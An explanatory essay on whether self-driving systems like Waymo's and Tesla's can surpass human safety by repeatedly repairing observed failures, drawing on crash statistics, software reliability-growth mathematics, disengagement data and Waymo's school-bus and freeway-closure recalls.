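# Can a Superhuman Driver Be Built by Fixing Failures One at a Time?

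## What is being claimed, and how reliable human drivers are

A self-driving system is a set of sensors and software that steers, accelerates and brakes a vehicle with no person at the controls. Several companies now run such vehicles as taxis in American cities. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the car by the end of June 2026. Engineers still disagree about how to make such a system safer than a human driver, and about how to tell whether it is.

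One proposed way to build a superhuman driver is to fix its failures one at a time. The developer puts cars on the road, records each mistake they make, finds the cause, changes the software or trains it on more examples, and sends the cars out again. Safety engineers call this cycle fly-fix-fly. The argument is that each repair removes a source of failures, so with enough miles the cars should crash less often than people do. Strange situations may keep causing crashes forever, provided that together they do less harm than human drivers do.

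Critics from safety engineering reply that very high reliability requires developers to act before something goes wrong. Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for some 30 years, writes in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that the industry began with the theory that enough data would eventually capture every unusual situation. He writes that it has since spent tens of billions of dollars and found too many such situations to catch. He allows that collecting data and fixing problems may have been enough while fleets were small, but argues that aviation would never have become as safe as it is by waiting for planes to crash. Engineers in this camp want developers to measure how much of the range of possible situations their tests cover, prove properties of the software mathematically, deliberately create hard conditions, and search the system's internals for inputs that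 break it.

Hardly anyone holds either view in its pure form. Koopman wants companies to fix an unusual case the first time they see it, and he accepts that some risk from novel cases will always remain. But he doubts whether developers can catch enough of them, and he thinks doing so is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all. Waymo checks each software release against acceptance criteria before deployment and maintains a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Because Waymo does more than fix failures as they appear, its record is not a clean test of that approach alone.

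The dispute also conflates whether repeated repair can produce a driver safer than people with whether anyone can know that it has. A participant in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, compared the problem to certifying airliners. Regulators can see in retrospect that most large airliners have had low accident rates, but when they certify a new type, they have difficulty telling whether it will be one of the safe ones. Similarly, a robotaxi might be safer than any human for years before the evidence could show it, and a dangerous one might drive a million miles without an accident by luck.

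### Failures, faults and nines

A failure is an event in which the system does something it should not, such as driving into a closed lane. A fault is a defect in the code, the trained model or the specification (the statement of what the system must and must not do) that produces failures under some conditions. In a 2025 podcast, the Center for Auto Safety's *Artificial Intelligence and Auto Safety with Phil Koopman*, Koopman described two crashes that show the difference. An empty Waymo car hit a utility pole because its software put such poles in the same category as blades of grass, which a car must be allowed to hit. A car from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, ran into a long bus because its software assumed every bus was 40 feet long. The software estimated the rear bumper's position from the front of the bus and discarded laser readings that conflicted with the estimate.

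The wrong assumptions were faults, and the crashes were the failures they caused. The fault about poles could have been present for a long time without causing a crash, because most poles stand behind a curb, which the software did treat as something to avoid. This pole stood in an alley without a curb.

The failure rate is the number of failures of a stated kind per mile or per hour of operation. A fault adds to this rate only as often as the conditions that trigger it occur. A serious defect triggered by alleys, for example, may add almost nothing for millions of miles and then a great deal when the cars move to a city with more alleys.

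Engineers often count reliability in "nines". Success 90 percent of the time is one nine, 99 percent is two and 99.9 percent is three, so each further nine cuts the failure rate to a tenth. In a 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy called progress in self-driving a march of nines, with each nine taking the same amount of work, and guessed that Tesla had got through two or three in his five years or so there. The early nines can come quickly. Koopman (2023) told a committee of the US House of Representatives about a Carnegie Mellon car that drove 2,800 miles to San Diego in 1995 with hands off the wheel 98 percent of the time, which is just short of two nines. He estimated that the industry had since spent perhaps $100 billion on the other 2 percent.

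A count of nines is meaningful only with a unit, such as a mile or a trip. A driver who causes one death per 100 million miles has eight nines of reliability per mile but seven per ten-mile trip.

Calling a driving system superhuman also means little without specifying whether the claim is about average or worst-case performance. Average performance is the share of all cases that a system gets right. Worst-case performance is how well it does in the cases it handles worst, however few they are. For example, nearly all stop signs stand on posts at intersections, so a car that obeyed every one of those but drove past the sign that swings out from the side of a stopped school bus would have an excellent average. Its worst-case performance would be poor, because it could hit a child crossing in front of the bus.

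### How often people crash

Americans drove 3,294 billion miles in 2024, and 39,254 people died in traffic crashes, according to *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The rate was 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles. It fell to 1.10 in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), and to 1.02 in the first half of 2026, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, though the first half of a year is usually safer than the second. The rate is therefore roughly one death per 100 million miles.

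That figure is only a round number. The National Safety Council, a nonprofit, gives 1.12 for the same half-year in *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*. The council counts deaths up to a year after the crash, while NHTSA counts them only up to 30 days. The rate varies more by state than by counting rule, with NHTSA's estimates for 2025 ranging from 0.47 in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico.

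Less severe crashes are far more common. The table divides the 2024 mileage by NHTSA's crash counts, except in the last row, which uses an NSC estimate that includes unreported crashes.

| Kind of crash, United States, 2024 | Number | Miles driven per crash |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal | 36,297 | 91 million |
| Injury | 1,676,700 | 2 million |
| All police-reported | 6,180,241 | 530,000 |
| All, with unreported crashes | about 13.1 million | 250,000 |

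Steven Shladover, a transportation engineer who helped found a research program on automated driving at Berkeley, converted such figures into hours of driving in Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations*. He got a fatal crash about every 3.6 million hours and an injury crash about every 61,000 hours, or 411 years and seven years of nonstop driving. He adds that complex software very rarely runs that long between failures, especially in a product that has to be affordable. His hourly figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because combined with the mileages in the table they imply different average speeds, 25 and 32 miles an hour.

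### Which crashes, and which drivers

"Superhuman" can mean anything from fewer minor crashes to fewer deaths, and a system may achieve one well before another. Over its first 22 million driverless miles, for example, Waymo (2024) reported 84 percent fewer crashes with an airbag deployment than human drivers, but only 48 percent fewer police-reported crashes. Part of that gap may come from differences in reporting. Waymo cites an NHTSA estimate that people don't report about 60 percent of property-damage crashes, while the company must report any contact that causes damage. The human benchmark is therefore least reliable for minor crashes, even though they are common. Deaths are nearly all counted, but they are so rare that Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for them.

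The human benchmark varies even for crashes of the same severity. Waymo compares its cars with human rates of 3.77 injury crashes, 1.61 airbag crashes and 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles. The injury rate is about seven times the national one in the table. Waymo leaves out freeways, focuses on the parts of cities where its cars drive, and adds an allowance for unreported injuries. It also counts each vehicle in a crash rather than each crash, since a two-car collision involves both drivers. Its human benchmark for San Francisco is more than three times the one for Phoenix.

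The
 comparison also depends on which human driver is chosen. The average includes people who are drunk, asleep or texting, so a car that beats the average might still be worse than a sober adult who is watching the road. NHTSA counts 30 percent of 2024 deaths in crashes with an alcohol-impaired driver, 29 percent in crashes that involved speeding and 8.2 percent in crashes that involved distraction. Many crashes belong to more than one group, but even if none did, about a third of the deaths would remain after removing all three. The death rate of the other drivers would then be at least a third of the average, because removing the bad drivers' miles along with their deaths can only raise the rate. This suggests that the careful driver is safer than the average by a factor of about three at most, or half a nine, though the bound is soft because police surely miss some distraction.

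Nobody can measure that driver directly. Waymo uses a model of such a driver, "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict", when it evaluates how well its cars avoid collisions. Waymo cannot turn the model into a crash rate because no one records how many miles people drive in that condition.

### One fatal error in ten billion decisions

The best-known attempt to express the reliability of human drivers in nines is *Humans are very reliable agents*, a LessWrong post by Alyssa Vance (alyssavance, 2022). Vance argues that self-driving lagged behind image and text generation because machine learning benchmarks reward average performance, while driving requires matching the human worst case. She calculates that if people make 100 decisions per mile and one person dies per 100 million miles, then one decision in 10 billion is fatal. Those odds are correct for her inputs, but the percentage she gives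 has one nine too many. One in 10 billion corresponds to ten nines, or 99.99999999 percent.

She compared this with text generation models from the AI safety group Redwood Research, which were about 99.997 percent reliable, and put the gap at five orders of magnitude. That figure matches the odds, not the misprint. She also pointed out that a standard test of handwriting recognition has only 10,000 images, a few of them ambiguous, so it could not show that a model had ten nines of reliability.

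Her remark that self-driving cars seemed "stuck in perpetual beta mode" is out of date. By June 2026 Waymo (2026) was driving more than 4 million miles a week. The estimate has held up better, but it depends on her rough guess of 100 decisions, and the replies to Vance's post identified more serious problems with the estimate.

ArthurB objected that a driver does not make 100 life-or-death decisions per mile. Most wrong decisions are harmless because the next decision corrects them. If a death required three wrong decisions in a row, each independent of the last, a driver who erred once in about 2,150 decisions would have one fatal sequence in 10 billion. Three and a half nines per decision is within reach of ordinary machine learning. But this calculation depends on the errors being independent. Software hard-coded to expect a 40-foot bus makes the same mistake at every step until the impact,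 and a drunk driver is not much better placed to correct the last error. ArthurB also complained that the average includes drunk and tired drivers. Douglas_Knight answered that the mean is the right comparison if machines replace everyone, and that a robot taxi should be compared with the average taxi driver, who is probably sober.

Other replies attributed part of human drivers' reliability to the roads and vehicles they use. RedMan noted that a century of highway and vehicle engineering accounts for some of it. romeostevensit gave the example of steering by joystick: drivers in tests steered more precisely with one but crashed more, because it was too easy to make an extreme input. A steering wheel is better suited to the mistakes people make with their hands. Robotaxis also get some of this protection, since wide lanes leave room for any driver to drift. But dadadarren argued that people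 have shaped these tasks around human patterns of error. That puts a machine at a disadvantage when it makes errors that road designers haven't planned for, such as misjudging where a bus ends.

Ivan Vendrov attributed human safety to what people do when they are unsure. Someone who sees something odd ahead slows down, so they don't have to classify it correctly at speed. He guessed that existing networks could reach six or seven nines of accuracy on handwritten digits if they could answer "I don't know" for the confusing 0.2 percent. Ash Gray doubted that this would carry over to harder tasks without a lot of engineering for each one. Koopman has the same doubt about cars, because machine learning tends to be overconfident in exactly the situations its training left out. Robotaxi companies employ remote assistants to supply human judgment in such situations, but this works only if the car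 requests help in time.

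## How fixing failures one at a time lowers the failure rate

### The repair loop at Waymo and Tesla

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes the repair cycle the company uses. A machine-learning model called the Critic reviews records of driverless trips and flags poor driving. Waymo then generates examples of what the car should have done and trains the driving model on them. It tests the retrained model in simulation, where the Critic checks that the problem is gone. Waymo releases the new version only after a safety review finds no unreasonable risk.

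Waymo does more than fix failures that have already happened on the road. It also trains its driving model in simulation, using rewards and penalties, so it can correct mistakes that no car has yet made in traffic. A separate validation layer in each car checks the trajectories the model generates and, if it works, can stop a dangerous maneuver even when nobody has diagnosed the underlying fault. Still, Waymo writes that no amount of simulation or test driving can replicate the range of situations its cars encounter when driving fully autonomously.

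The driving model, the simulator and the Critic all derive from one large model. Waymo presents this as a strength, but it could also be a weakness. If the shared model misreads some kind of object, the Critic may miss the resulting error for the same reason the driving model made it. The fault might then go undetected in a near miss, though a crash would still reveal it.

Tesla collects far more miles from customers using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a system that drives while they watch the road and take over when necessary. The car news site Carscoops reported in 2026 that they had covered more than 10.03 billion miles with it, including 3.7 billion in cities, and were adding about 29 million a day. But a supervised mile is less informative than a driverless one, because when a driver takes over, Tesla learns that someone was worried but not what the car would have done next.

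In January 2026 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that safe unsupervised driving would need roughly 10 billion miles of training data because "Reality has a super long tail of complexity" (quoted in CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?*, 2026). According to Electrek, he had earlier suggested that 6 billion would be enough. When Tesla's fleet passed 10 billion miles, the version customers used still needed a human supervisor.

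Andrej Karpathy led Tesla's self-driving software work from 2017 to 2022. In the interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel where he described the march of nines, he recalled that an early Waymo demonstration car drove him around Palo Alto perfectly in about 2014. He thought then that the product was very close, but it took many more years. One perfect drive is weak evidence that a car is nearly ready, because a car that fails once every hundred miles will still finish about 90 percent of ten-mile trips without a mistake.

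The repair cycle can produce a superhuman driver only if the developer notices the failures, can remove the cause of each one, and makes repairs that last without introducing new faults. The faults that remain undiscovered must also cause fewer failures in total than human drivers do. Some would remain even if the developer noticed every failure and repaired it perfectly, and how much harm they do after a given number of miles is partly a mathematical question.

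### What perfect repair guarantees

Suppose a driving system starts with N faults, and fault i causes failures at a rate of r_i per mile. The developer removes each fault the first time it causes a failure. The chance that fault i remains after T miles is then e^(−r_i·T). Each remaining fault adds its r_i to the failure rate, so the expected failure rate after T miles is the sum of r_i·e^(−r_i·T) over all N faults.

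*A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) showed that this sum has an upper limit that does not depend on the individual rates. By the time the cars have driven T miles, a fault that causes frequent failures has almost certainly been fixed, while one that almost never causes failures is probably still there but adds very little to the sum. The largest expected contribution from a single fault is 1/(eT), which occurs when its rate is exactly 1/T, so N faults together can contribute at most N/(eT).

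This result lets a developer who knows only the number of faults put a limit on the harm they will do at any point in the future. But the limit is high. With 1,000 faults and 100 million miles of driving, it guarantees only that failures will average no more than one every 272,000 miles. To guarantee no more than one per 100 million miles, which is roughly the human rate for fatal crashes, the cars would have to drive about 37 billion miles. Waymo's fleet, at 4 million miles a week, would need about 175 years. Tesla's customers would cover the distance in three and a half years, though with a human supervising.

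The ceiling describes the worst case, in which each of the 1,000 faults causes one failure per 100 million miles on average. Together they cause a failure every 100,000 miles at the start. After 100 million miles, about 368 faults remain, so the repairs have cut the failure rate by less than a factor of three.

Real faults differ widely in how often they cause failures, which keeps the overall failure rate below the worst case. If the rates of the 1,000 faults range over five powers of ten, with equal numbers in each, Bishop and Bloomfield's formula gives about one failure per 1.15 million miles after the same amount of driving. The worst-case rate is only about four times higher, so it is a fair guide to the order of magnitude.

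The ceiling rises in proportion to the number of failures each fault has to cause before engineers find it. If that number is three, the 37 billion miles become 110 billion. The formula also assumes that the cars keep meeting the same mix of situations. When a company opens in a new city, engineers have not yet fixed the faults that only that city triggers, so the failure rate can jump. Bishop and Bloomfield found a similar pattern in records from telephone exchanges. The exchanges' reliability sometimes fell below the predicted limit after long use, apparently because the manufacturer was still installing them at new sites that used the software differently. Over the long run, the failure rates in the data stayed roughly within the bound.

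Software failures can have a rate even if the program always makes the same mistake in the same situation. A program that assumes every bus is 40 feet long will make the same mistake with every longer bus, but the cars meet long buses at unpredictable times. In an experiment reported in *Software reliability*, which ran software repeatedly on independently generated inputs, the times between failures very nearly followed the exponential pattern that the formula assumes. Some engineers still object to giving software a failure rate. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, challenge the claim that software fails at random and that the statistics of hardware failure therefore apply to it. The objection has more force when conditions change, because a rate measured in Phoenix may not apply in Boston.

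### When rare faults outnumber common ones

The bigger difficulty is that nobody knows N, and it could be enormous. Koopman expects driving failures to have a heavy tail, meaning that very many rare kinds of failure together make up a large share of the total rate. *The Fly-Fix-Fly Antipattern for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, an excerpt from a 2019 paper by Koopman, Kane and Black, argues that a developer who relies on repair has to show that the cars have already met a large enough share of the failures they could ever have. The developer can't show this if many faults each cause trouble less than once, on average, in the whole test mileage, because most of those faults have never appeared. Koopman and his co-authors think repeated repair works best on a system that careful engineering has already made nearly perfect.

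How much a heavy tail slows progress depends on how quickly the number of faults grows as their rate falls. A power law can describe this growth, with the density of faults at rate r proportional to r^(−1−a), where a is at least 0 and at most 1. If a = 0, every tenfold range of rates contains the same number of faults, so as many faults cause a failure every 1 to 10 million miles as every 10 to 100 million. If a = 0.5, the number of faults roughly triples with each tenfold drop in rate.

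Multiplying this density by r·exp(−r·T), as in the sum above, and integrating over all r gives the remaining failure rate, which is proportional to T^(−(1−a)). If a = 0, driving ten times as many miles cuts the failure rate tenfold. If a = 0.5, the rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the mileage, so a tenfold cut takes a hundred times as many miles. The same method gives the number of repairs made along the way.

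| a | Total miles needed to gain one more nine | Repairs needed for each nine, compared with the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 times as many | the same number |
| 0.25 | 22 times as many | 2.2 times as many |
| 0.5 | 100 times as many | 10 times as many |
| 0.75 | 10,000 times as many | 1,000 times as many |

If improving a driving system consists mainly of repairs, Karpathy's march of nines is the case where a = 0. Even then, each nine takes ten times as many miles as the last, though the number of repairs stays the same. With a = 0.5, the work grows tenfold with every nine, and progress soon becomes very slow. Karpathy and Koopman both say that self-driving has a long way to go, but their descriptions imply different values of a.

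Given this, Musk's mileage targets look arbitrary. Going from 6 billion to 10 billion miles would cut the failure rate by 40 percent if a = 0, and by 23 percent if a = 0.5. Either cut would help, but adding a nine of reliability takes a 90 percent cut. A mileage target is meaningful only if the developer has some idea of how many faults remain and how rare they are.

A power law cannot continue forever, because it would imply an infinite number of faults. At some point there are no rarer faults left, and from there the failure rate falls at least as fast as the N/(eT) ceiling. But this doesn't help if no fleet will ever drive far enough to reach that point.

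### Evidence from older software

In 1984 Edward Adams published the classic measurements of fault rates, from a study of failures in nine of IBM's most widely used software products. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, sorted his faults into eight groups by how often they caused a failure. A fault in the most troublesome group caused a failure about once in 1.58 years of use, and one in the rarest group about once in 5,000 years. The proportion of faults in each group was very similar across all nine products.

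The two rarest groups made up 61.6 percent of the repairs but caused 2.9 percent of the failures that a typical user would see, while the two most frequent groups made up 1.4 percent of the repairs and caused 53.7 percent of the failures. Cobb and Mills used these figures to argue that developers should test software the way people use it. Ordinary use exposes the worst faults first, which helps anyone starting to fix a bad system. Perfecting a good system is harder, because once the frequent faults are gone, most of the remaining ones are so rare that removing one barely changes the failure rate.

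Adams's data also suggest that a averages a little over 0.5 across the whole range of faults. The faults in each group are about 3.2 times rarer than those in the group before. Among the most frequent faults, each step to a rarer group multiplies the number of faults by about 2.5, which corresponds to a = 0.8. Between the two rarest groups, the number rises by a factor of only 1.2, which corresponds to a = 0.15.

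Applying the formula for the remaining failure rate to the eight groups shows that perfect repair would cut the rate by a factor of about three as the customers' combined use grew from 10 years to 100, and by about five as it grew from 100 years to 1,000. Repair gets more effective as the tail thins out, but both reductions are well short of the tenfold reduction that a = 0 would bring. The tail may also be thicker than it looks, because users are least likely to have run into the rarest faults.

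This gradual thinning fits a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the fault rates follow a bell curve. Bishop and Bloomfield (2003), in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, cite work by Mullen showing that it fits Adams's data better than the power law Adams used. They suggest this is because a program reaches any given piece of code through a series of branching decisions, so the chance of running that code is a product of many probabilities, and such products tend towards a log-normal distribution. They tested this on a program of more than 10,000 lines written for the European Space Agency, and found that the rates at which its pieces of code ran and the failure rates of its known faults were both close to log-normal.

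A log-normal distribution is better for the developer than a power law. It has a peak, beyond which rarer faults become fewer instead of more numerous. Once the developer gets past the peak, each additional nine of reliability comes faster. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that with this distribution, the upper bound on the remaining failure rate for complex software is a half or a third of N/(eT).

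The faults of a driving system may not follow the same curve. Their rates depend on how often the world produces certain situations as well as on how often the computer runs certain code, and the supply of strange situations on public roads has no obvious limit. But many strange situations are coincidences of fairly ordinary ones, such as a stopped school bus in fog beside a broken traffic light. The probability of a coincidence is also a product of several probabilities, so the log-normal argument may apply to roads too. Even then, the curve's peak could lie at rates far below one per 100 million miles.

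The experiment with repeated runs gives the march of nines its most direct support. *Software reliability* reports that as engineers corrected errors in the software, the logarithm of its failure rate fell in nearly a straight line. Each correction therefore cut the failure rate by about the same percentage, so each nine took about the same number of corrections. But this was a controlled experiment, and it doesn't show that the line stays straight for the eight or so nines per mile needed to match human drivers on deaths.

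### Evidence from driverless cars

People outside the companies cannot measure a driving system's fault rates directly, because that requires records linking each failure to the fault that caused it. Researchers have instead used disengagements, in which a test car leaves autonomous mode and a human driver takes over. California requires companies that test on its roads to report them.

A reliability growth model describes statistically how failures become rarer as developers repair a system. Researchers fit it to the distances between past failures and use it to predict the distance to the next one. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) applied eight of these models to 528 disengagements that Waymo reported over 51 months, and compared their predictions with the actual distance to each next disengagement. Its best estimate for the end of the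 period was that Waymo's cars had an even chance of driving another 7,000 to 8,000 miles without a disengagement.

How well each model predicted failures is more informative than this estimate. The Goel-Okumoto model, which assumes a limited number of equally troublesome faults, was the most optimistic and became less accurate than the other models. The Musa-Okumoto model, which assumes that each repair cuts the failure rate by a fixed percentage, as in the march of nines, gave the best-calibrated predictions before the researchers adjusted any of them. Waymo's early test cars were therefore improving steadily, with no sign that their faults were about to run out.

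Other companies' records are less consistent. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021), by Min and colleagues, analysed 479 disengagements from December 2017 to November 2019 and found improvement at some but not all of four companies. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) reanalysed the same data and found that disengagements per mile fell each month by about 7 percent at Cruise and 14 percent at Pony AI, a Chinese-American company. The rate was flat at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, though its cars had driven few miles.

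Waymo's disengagement rate fell by about 2 percent a month, which is too little to distinguish from no change. Waymo already had the lowest rate of the four, at about one disengagement per 12,000 miles. A heavy tail would produce this slow progress, since the easy gains come first. But it could also mean that Waymo was moving its test cars to harder streets as they improved, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

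Disengagements are also a poor measure of safety. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, point out that test drivers sometimes take over unnecessarily or fail to notice a danger that causes no harm. As the software improves, drivers may trust it more and pay less attention, so they may take over less often even when they should. Zhao and colleagues add that a downward trend in disengagements does not show that the latest update was an improvement. Cruise had the clearest downward trend of the four companies, yet its software later caused the crash with the long bus.

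Crash reports avoid the problem of nervous or inattentive test drivers. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counts 537 incidents involving US vehicles with automated driving systems in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, most of which involved only property damage. The paper estimates that mileage grew about 3.3-fold, so incidents per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) also finds a downward trend in incidents per autonomous mile in California between December 2020 and November 2024, but the decline is small enough to be due to chance.

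A fall of more than 40 percent in one year is encouraging, though the mileage is an estimate based on the industry's own totals. The fall isn't a sound basis for calculating a, because the figures combine different companies, cities and software versions, and they include crashes that other drivers caused. Repairs can help a robotaxi avoid some of those crashes, but it can do little to avoid being hit from behind while waiting at a red light. The total crash rate will therefore level off at some point, even if the robotaxis' own faults keep disappearing at the expected rate.

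### Larger repairs and more miles

Supporters of repeated repair have a good reply to the heavy-tail argument. A learned system may generalize, so that training it on one failure also prevents many related ones, whereas the formulas above assume that each repair removes only one fault. A car that learns to go around one flooded street may also handle flooded streets that look quite different. So even if the tail of strange situations is very heavy, the tail of faults could be much lighter.

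If 1,000 faults fall into 50 families, and one repair removes a whole family, the worst-case failure rate after 100 million miles improves from one per 272,000 miles to one per 5.4 million. The mileage needed to guarantee a rate no worse than one failure per 100 million miles drops from 37 billion to 1.8 billion. The developer can also remove the rarest faults without ever seeing them, once a more common fault in the same family causes a failure.

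General knowledge might remove some faults before they cause a failure. Waymo's driving system includes a model that the company trained using Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, to interpret rare scenes. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle beside a physically clear lane. The model can prompt the car to take another route or turn around, which requires information about fires as well as lanes. In principle, the system can do this without having encountered a burning vehicle before.

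It is hard to tell how large the families are in practice, and Waymo's account gives no figures for how many related failures a typical repair prevents. Engineers may also identify a cause that is narrower than the real one. For example, they might train the car to recognize a particular long bus when the underlying problem was that it gave more weight to an assumption than to its laser readings. A change broad enough to fix many situations can also make the car worse at handling some that it used to handle well.

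Supporters can also point out that growing fleets collect miles ever faster. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts Waymo's rider-only mileage (miles with no human driver in the car) at 170.7 million through December 2025. Six months later it was 271.3 million, an increase of 59 percent. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year for 60 years covers 780,000 miles, which Waymo's fleet now covers in less than a day and a half. Situations that most people encounter once in a lifetime, if at all, therefore come up several times a week for the fleet.

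If the total kept growing by 59 percent every six months, it would increase tenfold every two and a half years. Waymo would gain a nine every two and a half years with a = 0, and every five years with a = 0.5. The total would reach 37 billion miles in a little over five years instead of 175. Such growth can't last indefinitely, but 37 billion miles is only about 1 percent of what Americans drive in a year, so even a modest robotaxi industry would reach it quickly.

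However, Waymo can't grow this much without going to new places, where its cars will meet situations that never came up in its old cities. Its mileage in Phoenix will help less in a city with snow. Growth also doesn't reduce the number of failures it takes to find the faults. With a = 0.5, a hundred times as many miles bring ten times as many failures in total, even as the rate per mile falls tenfold. If some of those failures are fatal, a larger fleet lets Waymo learn from them sooner but doesn't prevent those deaths.

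## Whether a fix holds

The calculations above assume that once a developer repairs a fault, it never causes another failure. Waymo's recent record gives reason to doubt this. Its cars kept passing stopped school buses after an update meant to prevent it. They also drove into closed freeway lanes in the spring of 2026 and again that autumn, after a recall.

A fix can fail to hold in four ways. It may correct one instance of a problem but not others like it, as when a developer corrects the assumed length of one model of bus but leaves the same mistake for trailers. It may cause a regression, a new or returning failure somewhere else in the system. The engineers may have misdiagnosed the cause and repaired something else. Or the specification may be wrong, so the software behaves badly even though it does exactly what its designers asked for.

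More training examples can widen a narrow fix, but they make a specification fault worse because the car learns the wrong rule more thoroughly. Outsiders often find it hard to tell which problem a company has, and a company can have several at once.

### Why retraining can change distant behavior

In conventional software, an engineer can often change one rule and look up which other parts of the program use it. A neural network doesn't store its rules separately. Its behavior comes from a very large number of numerical weights, most of which affect its response to many situations. Training the network on a failure adjusts the weights that contributed to the wrong answer, including weights it uses in other situations.

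Suppose a car adds up weighted evidence and changes lanes if the total is above zero. A hazard ahead adds 2, cones in the next lane subtract 1, and slow traffic there subtracts 1.5. With a hazard ahead and cones alongside, the total is 1, so the car moves into the closed lane. The developer trains it on this mistake, which lowers the hazard and cone weights by 0.8 each, to 1.2 and −1.8. The total is now −0.6, so the car stays in its lane.

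But a hazard ahead with slow traffic alongside used to score 0.5 and now scores −0.3. The car will no longer steer around debris in slow traffic, even though that situation has no cones and the developer never trained on it.

A small training step on one situation changes the network's output in another by an amount roughly proportional to the inner product of two gradients, one for each situation. Each gradient lists how sensitive the output is to every weight. If the two situations rely on the same weights, training on one also changes the output in the other. Situations that look nothing alike to a person may share many weights, so engineers can't predict the side effects by looking at the scenes.

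This overlap also lets one repair remove a whole family of faults, so a developer can't get that benefit without some risk of regressions. Mixing old examples in with the new ones reduces the risk, but only for situations the developer has examples of.

### Stopped school buses

Regressions can also arise from interactions between components. Waymo's software has a feature that keeps its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On August 20, 2025, the company released a version with a new method for predicting what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. This is Waymo's own account, from its recall notice to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). For a robotaxi company, a recall usually means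 a remote software update.

The feature had existed before without causing this behavior, and the new predictions may well have been better on average, but combining them caused the failure. It also exposed a fault in the specification, because Waymo had two sensible rules (wait for a stopped school bus, and keep out of a bus's way) and the system could prioritize the wrong one. A system with 20 such rules has 190 pairs that might conflict, and correcting the priority within one pair after a failure leaves the other 189 unchanged.

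In the first known case, on September 22, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove past it. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, while investigating a rise in such events. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open its own investigation on October 17, according to the agency's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo began sending out a fix in stages on November 5, and every affected car had it by November 17. The company knew of 12 citations related to the fault, the last on November 14, and no collisions.

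In December Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update. It believed its fixes were sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published this preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

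The November repair may have worked as intended, since the car did stop. But the failure recurred for a different reason. A person gave a wrong answer, and the design let that answer override the car's caution. Fixing the software's predictions could not have prevented that. Five human drivers also passed the same bus that morning.

Ten months later NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether an earlier recall's remedy was adequate. Most of the violations it had identified came after Waymo said the update was on every car, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's had documented six. The query replaces NHTSA's first investigation and is not a finding that the remedy failed. The NTSB was still investigating the Austin incidents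 when it published its account in March.

If "most" means a bare majority of violations came after the update, the rate could still have fallen a lot. The faulty version was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update was complete, and nearly a year passed between then and the query. Even excluding school holidays, the later period could be about four times as long, and Waymo's fleet was driving more miles. NHTSA hasn't published the total, so outsiders can't calculate the size of any fall.

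Still, the violations show that the update did not eliminate the failure. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That may mean a later change worked, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a car gets a citation only if somebody records the violation.

### Closed freeway lanes

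The freeway failures began in Phoenix, where one car on April 11, 2026, and five on April 19 drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had added measures to make its cars more aware of closures.

On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off a lane and into active construction. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a post by one passenger, who wrote that his car swerved around huge trucks and sped away from the police. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, this time until it could identify the root causes.

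The April measures seem to have fixed only one instance of the problem. They addressed closures that Waymo could know about in advance, while the cars in May drove in through gaps between cones. Waymo concluded that its software had failed to recognize the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The error in priorities resembles the one that led cars to drive past school buses.

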